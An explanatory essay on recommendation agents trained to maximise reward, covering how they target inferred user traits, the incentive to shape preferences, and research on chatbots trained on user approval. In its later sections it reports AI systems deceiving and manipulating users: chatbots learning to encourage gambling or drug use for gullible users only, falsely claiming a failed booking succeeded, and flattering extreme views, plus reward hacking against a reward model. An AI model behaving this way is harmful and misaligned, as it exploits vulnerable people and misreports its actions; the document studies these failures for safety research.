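# Recommendation agents that maximise reward: targeting inferred user traits and shaping user preferences

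## How a recommendation agent learns what to show

A recommender system chooses which items to show a user next from a catalogue too large to browse. Video apps, news feeds, music services and online shops all depend on one. A recommendation agent is a recommender system that makes this choice repeatedly and that its operator trains to maximise a reward, which is a number computed from the user's responses, such as clicks, minutes watched or thumbs-up. Reward measures behaviour, and it can be high even when the recommendations are not good for the user. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that determines what to show based on what the agent has observed.

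A recommendation agent can raise its reward in two ways. It can target users by inferring their traits and showing them what works on people with those traits. It can also shape users' preferences by showing them things that change what they like, so that its later recommendations succeed more often.

In the field's first decade, before it used rewards of this kind, recommendation systems mostly predicted ratings and similar judgments, according to *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from Spotify. The Netflix Prize, the best-known contest of that period, scored entrants on how closely they could predict the ratings people gave to films. With the mobile web, systems moved to signals that users give unintentionally, such as clicks, scrolling and dwell time (how long someone stays on an item). People give ratings to report an opinion,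 but their clicks show it only indirectly and sometimes reflect something else.

### Recommendation as a decision process

Researchers who want an agent to plan ahead usually write the problem down as a Markov decision process, a standard model of someone making a series of choices in a world that responds to them. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, set one out for a small political feed. The feed makes 30 recommendations to a user, one at a time, and each is an article from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The process has five parts:

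- The state is what the agent has on record when it chooses. Here it consists of six counters: for each source, how many articles the agent has shown so far and how many of them the user clicked.
- The action is the next article: left-wing, centrist or right-wing.
- The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. If the agent shows a left-wing article, the "left-wing shown" counter goes up by one for certain. The "left-wing clicked" counter goes up with whatever probability this user has of clicking left-wing articles.
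- The reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.
- The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A click one step ahead counts γ times as much as a click now, a click two steps ahead γ² times as much, and so on.

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for the present choice and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow. The horizon is the number of future steps that count in this sum. A discount factor γ below 1 gives later rewards gradually less weight, so the horizon has no sharp cutoff. Kasirzadeh and Evans set γ at 0.999, so the thirtieth click is worth about 97% as much as the first, and the agent gains almost nothing by getting a click earlier.

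Clicks are only one possible reward. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a short-video platform that trains partly on users' answers to satisfaction questionnaires. But both the reward and the state have to come from something the platform can record.

Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate why that restriction matters with two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a media platform. The platform showed both the same three articles about student politics, and both clicked all three. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. Their click histories match, so the agent is in the same state with each of them. It therefore has to make the same forecast for both about the next article, which is on federal politics, even though Alice is more likely to read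 it.

Suppose half the people with this record resemble Alice and would click the federal article 60% of the time, while the other half resemble Bob and would click it 20% of the time. The agent's best forecast for either student is 40%. If the student clicks, the odds that she resembles Alice rise to three to one, and the forecast for the next such article rises to 50%. If she ignores it, the forecast drops to about 33%. The agent infers a student's interest in politics from what she clicks and ignores, because it can't observe that interest directly.

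Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a hidden variable to the model for the user's actual interests, to the extent that recorded behaviour does not capture them. These interests affect whether the user clicks on the next recommendation, which is why they are worth inferring. The article shown now may also change the user's later interests, which makes it possible for the agent to shape them. A formal analysis of the agent's incentives starts from this second causal link.

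### Three kinds of learner

Whether an agent has any use for that second link depends on what its training counts.

A static predictor counts nothing beyond the response to a single item. It learns from logged data how likely a given user is to click a given item, and the system shows the items with the highest scores. *MTRec* (2025) describes a typical one: the baseline model on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users, which learned from labels recording whether each user had clicked each video. (The same paper points out that someone who clicks a video is not necessarily satisfied after watching it.)

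A bandit, named after the slot machine, also aims for the next click, but it chooses the data it learns from. If it has shown a user ten left-wing articles and only one centrist article, it may try another centrist one because it has little data on how the user responds to them. It treats the user's click probabilities as fixed but unknown, so it ignores any effect the current article has on how the user will respond to later ones.

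Reinforcement learning aims to maximise the whole discounted sum of rewards. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate for each pair of state and action of the total discounted reward to expect if the agent takes that action now and chooses as well as it can afterwards. After each step, the method moves the estimate towards the reward received plus γ times the best estimate available in the new state. Repeated updates let a later click raise the estimated value of the earlier choice that made it more likely.

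The difference shows up with a user who clicks on 30% of left-wing articles, 25% of centrist ones and 10% of right-wing ones. A static predictor with good data shows this user left-wing articles, and so does a bandit once it has tried the alternatives. A reinforcement learner will show a right-wing article if doing so raises expected later clicks, after discounting, by more than the 0.2 expected clicks it gives up now. It might do so to learn something about the user, or because the article changes the user. If the discount factor γ is zero, later clicks don't count, so neither reason applies.

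Static predictors can change people too. A feed that shows someone left-wing articles every day for a year may well change that person's politics, whatever method chose the articles. But the static predictor's training doesn't reward it for causing the change, at least within one round of training on fixed data.

### What large platforms run

Facebook released Horizon, its platform for applied reinforcement learning, in 2018, and tried the method on notifications, a narrower job than ranking a feed. YouTube researchers described a reinforcement-learning recommender in 2019. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite Facebook's work as a sign that major platforms had begun to adopt such systems. They had, but *RecoMind*, a Pinterest paper by Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025), still described web-scale recommenders as mostly supervised models that optimise for the immediate response, and called reinforcement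 learning at that scale scarce. It gives two reasons: an agent has to explore hundreds of millions of items, and rebuilding a working production system is expensive and risky.

One deployed long-horizon recommendation agent uses a state made up of a user embedding (a list of numbers summarising the person's interests), the most recent items shown, and the user's reactions to them. Its reward is the predicted probability that the user saves the video. The agent trains in a simulator rather than on live users. The simulator is built from the company's existing click-and-save predictor, which had learned from 700 million sessions. Each episode is one session and ends when the user leaves.

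With γ at 0.75, a save ten steps ahead counts for about 6% as much as a save now, and all the weights add up to only four steps' worth of reward. This horizon is short compared with the political feed's but longer than a bandit's. In a live test on 40 million users, the new policy produced 8.85% more videos watched, 15.81% more watches of at least ten seconds and 3.69% more saves than a policy that always chose the item with the best immediate score. Looking a few steps ahead therefore helped, but the test doesn't separate two possible reasons. The agent may have ordered videos better for people's existing tastes, or it may have shifted those tastes slightly during the session. The simulator keeps the user embedding fixed, so it could represent a shift in tastes only through the last few items and reactions.

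Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has optimised over much longer periods. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. The company first used the method on live streams to raise revenue, with over 20 million users in the treatment group. On the short-video feed in late 2024, it raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. These effects look very small next to Pinterest's, though the baselines and measures differ. The paper treats a retention gain of 0.02% as highly significant on a platform of that size.

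The larger change of the past two years is the generative recommender, which uses techniques from language models. Each item gets a short code made of tokens, and the model takes a user's history and generates the code of the next item, much as a chatbot generates the next word. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) calls this a natural entry point for reinforcement learning, since developers can train the model on rewards after its initial training, as they do with chatbots. According to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026), such a model is usually used at the retrieval stage, where it proposes hundreds of candidates for another model to rank. In end-to-end systems such as OneRec, the model replaces the whole chain, and its first few outputs go straight to the user.

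*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges a weakness in the first version, which was trained only against a reward model, a second network that estimates how users would respond. This left room for reward hacking, in which the generator produces outputs that score well with the reward model but don't please users. The second version also learns from real users' responses, and the report credits this change with a significant increase in the time people spend in the app. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a method, also deployed by Kuaishou, in which the reward model steers the generator while it is serving users. The operator can therefore change the mix of objectives without retraining the generator.

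How much of a user's future a recommender is trained to account for depends on which rewards the training adds up, not on whether the method is called reinforcement learning. In a generative recommender, for example, the steps can be the tokens of a single recommendation, with the reward arriving once the user has responded to it. Training of that kind accounts for no more of the user's future than a bandit does.

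The set of possible actions is also growing. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) reports that an industrial system that makes personalised videos increased advertising revenue in live tests. The system makes the videos shortly before they are shown, because generating them on the spot is still too slow. An agent like this does not have to wait for someone to upload the item that would work best on a given user.

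### Where the worry comes from

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, brought the worry about shaping to a wide readership in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that an algorithm rewarded for clicks does best by changing users' preferences so that their clicks become more predictable, and that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He had made a similar case shortly before in a WIRED article with Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg. *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019), a notice from Russell's research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), summarises their proposal that a body like the US drug regulator organise trials of these algorithms' effects before release, since the algorithms can modify preferences. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell contrasts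 adjusting recommendations to suit people with manipulating people "to make them more predictable in their clicking behaviour", which is close to the distinction between targeting and shaping.

Some steps in the argument are weaker than others. It assumes that the agent's training counts later clicks, which was true of at most a minority of deployed recommenders in 2019. It also assumes that recommendations change preferences enough for the agent to detect the effect despite the noise in people's behaviour. One can accept the principle and still doubt that this happens, because changing people is hard and a system that is still learning to read their present tastes can improve more easily by doing that. The step from predictability to extremism is also weak. Someone who never clicks anything is perfectly predictable but earns the agent no reward, so training favours shifting users towards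 clicking more, and whether more extreme users do click more is an empirical question.

In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) acknowledged to a US Senate subcommittee that the claim rests on "theoretical analysis and simulations". He presented the link to extremism as common sense and said that the platforms' secrecy prevents large-scale experiments. Kasirzadeh and Evans explored his worry by simulating a political feed.

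### Traits and preferences

To tell targeting from shaping one has to say what about the user stays put. A trait is a feature of the user that the agent's choice does not change within the period considered: age, say, or gullibility, or the political leaning someone had on arriving. A preference is the user's disposition to respond well to one kind of content rather than another, and recommendations may change it. The agent can only infer a trait and act on it. A preference it can infer, act on and also alter. (Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, which does no harm in their model, where one variable stands for all of them.)

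Whether something counts as a trait or a preference depends on the period considered. Pinterest's agent treats the user embedding as fixed during a session, so within that model a taste for cookery videos is a trait. Over a year the same taste is a preference, because months of cookery videos may have produced it. A leaning "at the start" counts as a trait because nothing the agent shows can alter a fact about the past, though the user's leaning today can still change. Gullibility looks more stable, but years of a certain kind of feed could plausibly raise or lower it. In a later statement to the Senate, Russell spoke of recommenders gradually modifying people's "preferences and personalities". If he is right about personalities, very little about a user apart from fixed facts such as date of birth can safely be called a trait over a long enough period.

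## Targeting a trait the agent has inferred

Kasirzadeh and Evans's political feed can end up choosing articles based on the user's politics, although its only data is clicks. Researchers draw the decision problem as a graph to work out when an agent will choose content based on a trait it has inferred, and when the trait makes no difference to what it shows.

### The recommendation diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph with three types of node. Decision nodes are the agent's choices, utility nodes are what it maximises, and structure nodes are all the other facts in the model. An arrow into a decision node means the agent knows the value of the node the arrow comes from when it chooses. Every other arrow represents a causal influence. The arrows never form a loop, and no arrow leaves a utility node.

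Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw one for a system that picks posts to maximise clicks. "Posts to show" is the decision and "clicks" is the utility. The diagram has six arrows:

| Arrow | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Original opinions → model of opinions | The user's opinions on arrival affect the behaviour from which the platform estimates them |
| Model of opinions → posts to show | The agent has this estimate when it chooses |
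| Original opinions → influenced opinions | The user's earlier opinions mostly carry over |
| Posts to show → influenced opinions | The posts may change the user's opinions |
| Posts to show → clicks | Some posts get more clicks than others, whoever sees them |
| Influenced opinions → clicks | Users click according to the opinions they hold by then |

The user's original opinions are a trait because no chain of arrows in the diagram leads from the posts to those opinions. The diagram's single decision can be the choice of a whole policy, so the analysis also covers an agent that makes repeated recommendations.

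(In a later version of the diagram, Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, leaves out the model of opinions. The 2021 version suits targeting better, because a real agent has only an estimate of what the user thinks.)

### When the choice depends on the trait

A variable has value of information if the agent could expect more reward by observing it before choosing. To check this, one can compare the best expected reward with and without an arrow from the variable to the decision.

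Suppose half of users lean left and half lean right. Users click a post that matches their leaning 30% of the time and any other post 10% of the time. An agent with no information about a user's leaning gets a click 20% of the time, whichever post it shows. If it has a model that correctly infers the leaning of 80% of users on each side, it can get 26% by showing posts that match the inferred leaning. If it could observe the leaning directly, it would get 30%. The model therefore adds six clicks per hundred posts, and direct observation would add another four.

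A variable X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. A policy responds to X if, in at least one case, changing X would change the decision, either directly or through other variables that X affects. In symbols, D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε) for some value x and some ε, where ε stands for all the background factors that the diagram leaves out, D(ε) is the decision without this change, and D_x(ε) is the decision after someone sets X to x.

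A variable can have value of information without having a response incentive. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. The altitude has value of information because the pilot would gain from knowing it, but it has no response incentive because the pilot's decisions can't depend on it.

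Everitt and colleagues prove that one can check from the diagram alone whether a response incentive on a variable is possible. One first deletes the arrow to the decision from any observation that adds no information about the agent's reward, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. The original diagram admits a response incentive on the variable if and only if the reduced diagram still has a directed path, one that follows the arrows, from the variable to the decision.

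The paper applies this test to a different example, but applying it to the recommender takes only three steps:

1. The agent's only observation is the model of opinions, so there is only one arrow to check, the one from the model to the posts.
2. Hold the posts fixed and ask whether the model still helps to predict clicks. It does, because the user's original opinions affect both the model and, by way of the influenced opinions, the clicks. The agent observes neither set of opinions directly, so nothing else it knows makes the model redundant. The arrow stays. (This agrees with a remark in the paper that deleting useless arrows leaves this diagram unchanged.)
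3. The path from original opinions to the model to the posts is therefore intact, and the diagram admits a response incentive on original opinions.

None of these steps uses the arrow from the posts to the influenced opinions. Without that arrow, posts couldn't change anyone's mind, but the agent would still have a reason to target the inferred trait. It would no longer have a reason to change opinions, which the paper calls an instrumental control incentive.

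Saying that the diagram "admits" a response incentive means only that the incentive exists for some set of numbers that fits the diagram. If 90% of users in the example leaned left and everything else stayed the same, only 31% of the users the model labels right-leaning would actually lean right. Showing one of these users a left-wing post would get a click about 24% of the time, compared with about 16% for a right-wing post. The optimal policy would therefore show everyone left-wing posts, so there would be no response incentive. A rough guess about a rare trait can be useless to the agent even when the trait strongly affects clicks.

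### How a trait can matter without being an input

In the paper's other example, a university trains a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. The example assumes that race affects which school a student attends, that the school affects the quality of their education, that education affects the university grade, and that gender affects none of these.

The diagram admits a response incentive on race but not on gender, even though gender is an input to the predictor and race is not. Gender adds no information about the grade once the school is known, so the test removes the arrow from gender to the predicted grade. The arrow from the school stays, which leaves a path from race to school to predicted grade.

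Response incentives are related to counterfactual fairness, a standard that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A decision is counterfactually fair with respect to race if the person would have had the same chance of each outcome had their race been different, including any effects of that difference on things like which school they attended. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy fails this standard for a sensitive trait exactly when the trait has a response incentive. If gender has no response incentive, a badly trained predictor could still treat men and women differently, but doing so would not increase its reward.

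If the university removes the school from the inputs, the response incentive on race disappears. But race then acquires value of information, because the predictor can no longer get the same information from the school. If the university later adds an input that happens to correlate with race, that input will be useful for prediction.

In a recommender, the click history corresponds to the school in the university example. Suppose a platform removes age from the agent's inputs. Age can still influence the next recommendation through past clicks if people of different ages click different things and those clicks help to predict later ones. The platform can't easily remove the click history, as the university did with the school, because the agent would lose most of its information about people's tastes, including the tastes they want it to cater to.

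Removing one record may not stop the agent from targeting a trait if another record holds the same information. Suppose search history and click history reveal a user's politics equally well. One optimal policy uses only the searches and another uses only the clicks, so neither record has a response incentive by itself. Under Carey's later definition, which applies to sets of variables, the two records together have a response incentive because every optimal policy responds to at least one of them.

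The causal definition also misses cases where a trait is only correlated with what the agent observes. Suppose a user's home town affects both their religion and which football clips they watch, but religion has no effect on the clips. An agent that bases its recommendations on those clips may show people of different religions quite different things. Religion still has no response incentive, because changing a user's religion without changing their home town would change nothing the agent observes. A regulator worried about unequal treatment might reasonably object to that result.

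### How well behaviour reveals traits

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives. The strength of the incentive to target a trait depends on how accurately the agent can infer the trait and how much it gains by acting on it.

Researchers have studied how to infer people's traits from their data for over a decade. A well-known early study, by Michal Kosinski and colleagues in 2013, used Facebook Likes. In a later overview, Matz and Kosinski (2019) wrote that Likes, tweets and transaction records are enough to estimate attributes such as political ideology and sexual orientation. The early studies needed large labelled datasets and purpose-built classifiers, but a general-purpose language model can now make similar inferences without special training.

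In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed messages in which users stated their demographics. They then used an open-weights model, Llama 3.3 70B, to infer each user's country, gender and age bracket. The model's weighted F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. This score runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when the model puts people in the wrong group and when it misses members of the right one.

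The study also included the YouTube watch histories of 212 of the Indian users, which are closer to the data a video recommender has. From these the model scored 0.86 for gender, 0.72 for religion, 0.51 for income and 0.29 for voting preference. Because 174 of the 212 were men, answering "man" every time would already score about 0.74 for gender. On five of the six traits tested, watch histories gave lower scores than ChatGPT logs, Google searches and YouTube searches, the other three kinds of record in the study.

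The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. In the larger group it recognised only half of the women, often because it took technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, and it correctly identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. I expect a recommendation agent to make somewhat different mistakes, since it learns from users' responses rather than labels.

If the agent shows a woman items that men tend to click and she ignores them, its reward falls, and further training corrects the error. The agent only needs to find the patterns in past clicks that predict later ones, and never has to represent gender as such.

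The ads a platform shows someone can reveal that person's traits. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) used a language model to infer the traits of 891 Australian Facebook users from the 435,314 ads they had been shown. The model got gender right for 75% of users and party preference for 40%, against 50% and 20% for random draws from the population's known distribution. For income, it did no better than always guessing the most common bracket. Since some of the users' traits could be inferred from the ads alone, delivery must have varied with those traits or with something correlated with them. Meta removed political beliefs, religion and other sensitive categories from advertisers' detailed targeting options in 2022, partway through the data collection. The study can't separate the effect of the platform's optimisation from that of the targeting advertisers could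 still do, but it cites earlier audits that found skewed delivery even when the targeting was neutral.

There is less evidence that the traits that raise the most concern about targeting can be inferred. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) reports that a week of browsing traces reveals demographic and occupational traits better than lifestyle and personality. None of these studies tested for grief, compulsive gambling or gullibility, though language models trained on user feedback can learn to single out gullible users.

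### How much acting on a trait adds

*Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known field evidence. Its three Facebook experiments reached over 3.5 million people and used Likes to pick audiences with a particular level of extraversion or openness to experience. Ads written to suit the audience's personality got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or generic ones.

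These gains are relative. If one person in a hundred clicks a generic ad, a 40% gain raises that to 1.4 in a hundred. That would persuade very few more people, but training on millions of clicks would strongly favour an agent that pursued the gain.

Dean Eckles and colleagues objected in a letter to the journal that the experiments did not assign ads to people at random. Facebook's own system decides who within an audience sees each ad, and it favours people likely to respond. The people who saw the matched ads may therefore have differed from those who saw the others in ways unrelated to personality. Studies run through the platform's ad tools generally have this problem. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* reports signs that Meta's ad manager did not distribute that study's ads at random either. Matching may still work, but the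 objection makes the 40% and 50% figures unreliable estimates of its effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran a cleaner test of a related question. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them. The researchers tried three ways of personalising the attempt:

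- They put the participant's initial attitude, and the participant's explanation of it, into the model's prompt.
- They fine-tuned models on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political facts about each participant.
- They used the same information to train a reward model, which then picked the most persuasive of several candidate replies.

Averaged over all three methods, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. A basic instruction to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.34 points, and telling the model to provide facts and evidence moved them 2.29 points more than that.

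The study suggests that knowing someone's demographics adds little once a persuader is already talking to them. Every model could read the participant's replies and adapt to them, so even the "unpersonalised" conversations were partly tailored. Targeting could still be valuable to a recommender, because a recommender can choose the subject, which the study fixed in advance. Showing a cyclist a bicycle rather than a lipstick surely makes much more difference than choosing between two ways of arguing about the same tax.

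### The cyclist, the widow and the gambler

An agent might show bicycles to a keen cyclist, videos about grief to a woman whose husband has just died, and betting content to a compulsive gambler.

Suppose 1% of users have any given trait. Users with the trait click the item that matches it 30% of the time, and other users click it 1% of the time. Users click a popular comedy clip 10% of the time, with or without the trait. An agent that counts only the next click should switch from comedy to the matching item once it is more than 31% sure that the user has the trait. One click on the matching item raises the probability that the user has the trait from 1% to 23%, which is not enough. A second click in a row raises it to 90%, so the agent should switch.

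This calculation and the diagram are the same for all three users. In the diagram, the trait affects past clicks, which affect what the agent shows next. The response incentive is equally strong for all three traits.

The consequences differ greatly between users. The cyclist probably enjoys the bicycles. The widow may find comfort in hearing from other bereaved people, or the videos may keep her awake every night, and her clicks could look the same either way. The gambler may lose his rent money. Adding a node to the diagram for the user's wellbeing, with an arrow into it from the posts, would not change the optimal policy as long as that node has no effect on clicks.

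The gambler's case is plausible. Chen and colleagues found that socioeconomically vulnerable groups in their Australian data saw more gambling ads than others, though the study did not identify compulsive gamblers. Whether showing betting to the gambler counts as exploitation depends on facts about his interests and self-control that a click record doesn't contain. An operator who wants the agent to keep showing bicycles but stop showing betting therefore has to give it information besides clicks.

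## Learning to single out users who can be exploited

A thumbs-up is as poor a measure of a user's wellbeing as a click. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to earn approval from simulated users. The chatbots learned to give harmful advice to the users who would approve of it and ordinary advice to everyone else. A chatbot's decision is much like a recommendation agent's, although the chatbot writes its replies instead of picking them from a catalogue.

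The study calls a user gameable if harmful means can lead that user to give positive feedback.

### Training on simulated approval

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta that had already been through safety training. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 130,000 opening situations. Each round of training then had four steps:

1. The chatbot holds one conversation from each of a fresh batch of opening situations.
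2. A second language model plays the user and rates the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rest drop out.
4. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely. KTO suits this kind of feedback because it doesn't need two competing replies to the same message.

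The updated chatbot starts the next round, and training continues until the ratings level off. An operator could do the same with real people by deploying a chatbot, collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and retraining it. Williams and colleagues point out that recommender systems already learn this way.

They built four environments and at first made every user gameable:

| Environment | Situation | What the simulated user rewards | What the chatbot learned |
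| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-talk | A user with a problem such as gambling, drinking or violence talks to a therapy chatbot | Support for the harmful habit | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking-assistance | A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails and only the chatbot can see the error | Replies that mention no error | To claim success, to talk the user out of booking, or to carry on as if nothing had happened |
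| Action-advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and may then do it | The conversation that follows a pleasant first experience | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| Political-questions | A user asks a politically charged question | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the chatbot behaved well almost everywhere, apart from some cases in action-advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. This surprised the researchers, because KTO can only reinforce replies the chatbot happens to produce and doesn't search for new strategies.

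The researchers repeated the training with three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour rose in those too. They tuned these runs less carefully and regard the results as a lower bound. The evidence on singling out users, however, comes from Llama.

### When one user in fifty is gameable

Many users in something like therapy would presumably rate a hard truth higher than bad advice, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy-talk users into two groups. In the overspending scenario, for example, gameable users wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend, and the others wanted it to tell them not to. The chatbot also had notes on each user, as if from earlier sessions. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions.

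Even with only 2% of users gameable, the chatbot learned to give harmful replies to those users and appropriate ones to the rest.

One comparison, from a run with 10% gameable users, involves Pedro, a restaurant owner addicted to methamphetamine. He has been clean for three days, is exhausted, and asks whether a small dose would get him through the week. If the notes describe him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the chatbot tells him to take the drug. If they describe him as willing to examine what his addiction has done to his family, it urges him not to and suggests other ways to stay alert. His message and the rest of the notes are the same in both cases.

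A hypothetical example shows why an agent can increase its reward by detecting even such a rare trait. Suppose a harmless reply gets a reward of 0.5 from an ordinary user and −0.5 from a gameable one, while a harmful reply gets −1 from an ordinary user and 1 from a gameable one.

| Policy | Ordinary users (98%) | Gameable users (2%) | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless replies to all | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.48 |
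| Harmful replies to all | −1 | 1 | −0.96 |
| Harmful replies to gameable users only | 0.5 | 1 | 0.51 |

Targeting gameable users raises the average rating by 0.03 points, their 2% share multiplied by the 1.5-point increase in each one's rating. If their share is smaller, the gain shrinks in proportion but stays above zero. If the chatbot can tell the two groups apart perfectly, every optimal policy treats them differently, so gameability has a response incentive however rare it is.

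Training can reinforce harmful replies to gameable users even though the average gain is only 0.03, because it selects the top-rated sixteenth of conversations rather than comparing averages. With these numbers, a harmful reply to a gameable user scores higher than anything else the chatbot can do. Once the chatbot gives such replies regularly, 2% of the conversations could supply almost a third of the positive examples, if all users' conversations are ranked together. In the LessWrong post that accompanies the paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers suggest that the number of gameable examples matters more than their share. Similarly, a model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris.

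### How the chatbot recognises them

Notes that practically call someone gullible make the job easy. Williams and colleagues tried weaker clues, this time with half of the users gameable:

- They removed the notes but left fairly clear signs in the user's message. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before.
- They removed the notes and made the messages hard to tell apart. The chatbot struggled when it had one turn but had no trouble with two.
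- They gave both groups identical openings, so that only the user's later replies could help. The chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.
- They kept the notes, but the groups differed only in their favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot again learned faster than it had from the notes about gullibility.

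The researchers think that describing a user as gullible may have made the safety-trained chatbot more careful at first. As with age and click histories, deleting the sensitive field from a profile may not protect the user, because even a favourite colour can stand in for gullibility if the two are correlated.

These follow-ups don't show that a chatbot can find gameable users who are both rare and hard to recognise. With the invented rewards above, a harmful reply raises expected reward only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. Suppose the chatbot flags 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others, as it did with identical openings, although Williams and colleagues expect these rates to change with the share of gameable users. If 2% of users are gameable, only about 7% of those it flags are gameable, and exploiting them would lower its expected reward. To pass 50%, it would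 need three independent signals of that strength, all indicating that the user is gameable. A companion app that talks to someone every day could easily collect three signals, but a search box might not.

The problem is smaller when developers train chatbots on ratings from paid annotators, as they usually do. The chatbot normally has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

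### How much the simulation shows

No real person rated these replies. The researchers simulated gameable users by instructing the rating model to approve of bad advice, so the experiment can't show how many real people would approve of it. Williams and colleagues answer that the 2% result makes the exact number less important, because a model can learn to single out even a small minority of users who reward harmful advice.

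They give four reasons to expect such a minority: people like validation, they rate a reply before its consequences arrive, they often can't see what the chatbot did behind the scenes, and some rate maliciously to steer the system. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) supports the last reason. It shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users is enough to make a model spread false information.

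The 2% argument is strongest for therapy-talk, the only setting where the researchers tested targeting. Booking-assistance doesn't need the argument, because no user can see that the booking failed. The booking tool fails every time, which is unrealistic, though real tools do sometimes fail. In the weakest case, action-advice, users who try the harmful thing enjoy it and then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The researchers call this setup unrealistic. They suggest that a chatbot could pick out the few people who do react this way, but they did not test this. They aimed to show that this behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does.

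Some evidence comes from studies of real people. Williams and colleagues point to a user study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which chatbots trained on human ratings learned to mislead their raters. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), a later paper on assistants that target vulnerable users, cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues with advisers that had a hidden objective. The advisers, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, raised people's odds of choosing an inferior option five- to eightfold, and people still rated them as helpful. The experimenters gave the advisers their objective, so the study doesn't show that training produces such behaviour, but it does suggest that users wouldn't give it low ratings.

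The same paper cites a study by Akbulut and colleagues of 10,101 people, which found that a model's propensity to manipulate does not reliably predict how well it manipulates. The frequency of harmful replies in the simulation is therefore a poor guide to how many people would act on them.

The conversations were also very short, with one turn in therapy-talk and political-questions and two in the other environments. In early experiments the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm was not much greater than with one or two steps. They attribute this to their optimisation method and predict that better methods will make long-horizon manipulation more effective.

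For targeting, though, the short horizon makes the result more worrying. Therapy-talk consists of one reply and one rating, which makes it a bandit problem, so a platform doesn't need long-horizon reinforcement learning to exploit people this way. The study provides little evidence about shaping, because the gullible users were gullible before the conversation began and changing them would not have raised the chatbot's reward. The researchers chose the term "feedback gaming" over the older "feedback tampering" partly because tampering suggests deeper and more lasting changes to the user. Action-advice comes closest to shaping, because there the chatbot raises later ratings by changing what the user does.

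### Safety data and a judge

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing safety examples into every round of training. They used two public collections of human judgments about harmful and harmless replies, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF. Harm fell only a little, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. This is probably because the safety examples don't include notes about a gullible user, so a chatbot can learn to behave well on them and still behave badly when such notes are present.

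They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. To identify harm, they tried a simple question, a long list of principles and a five-point scale. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best and none solved the problem.

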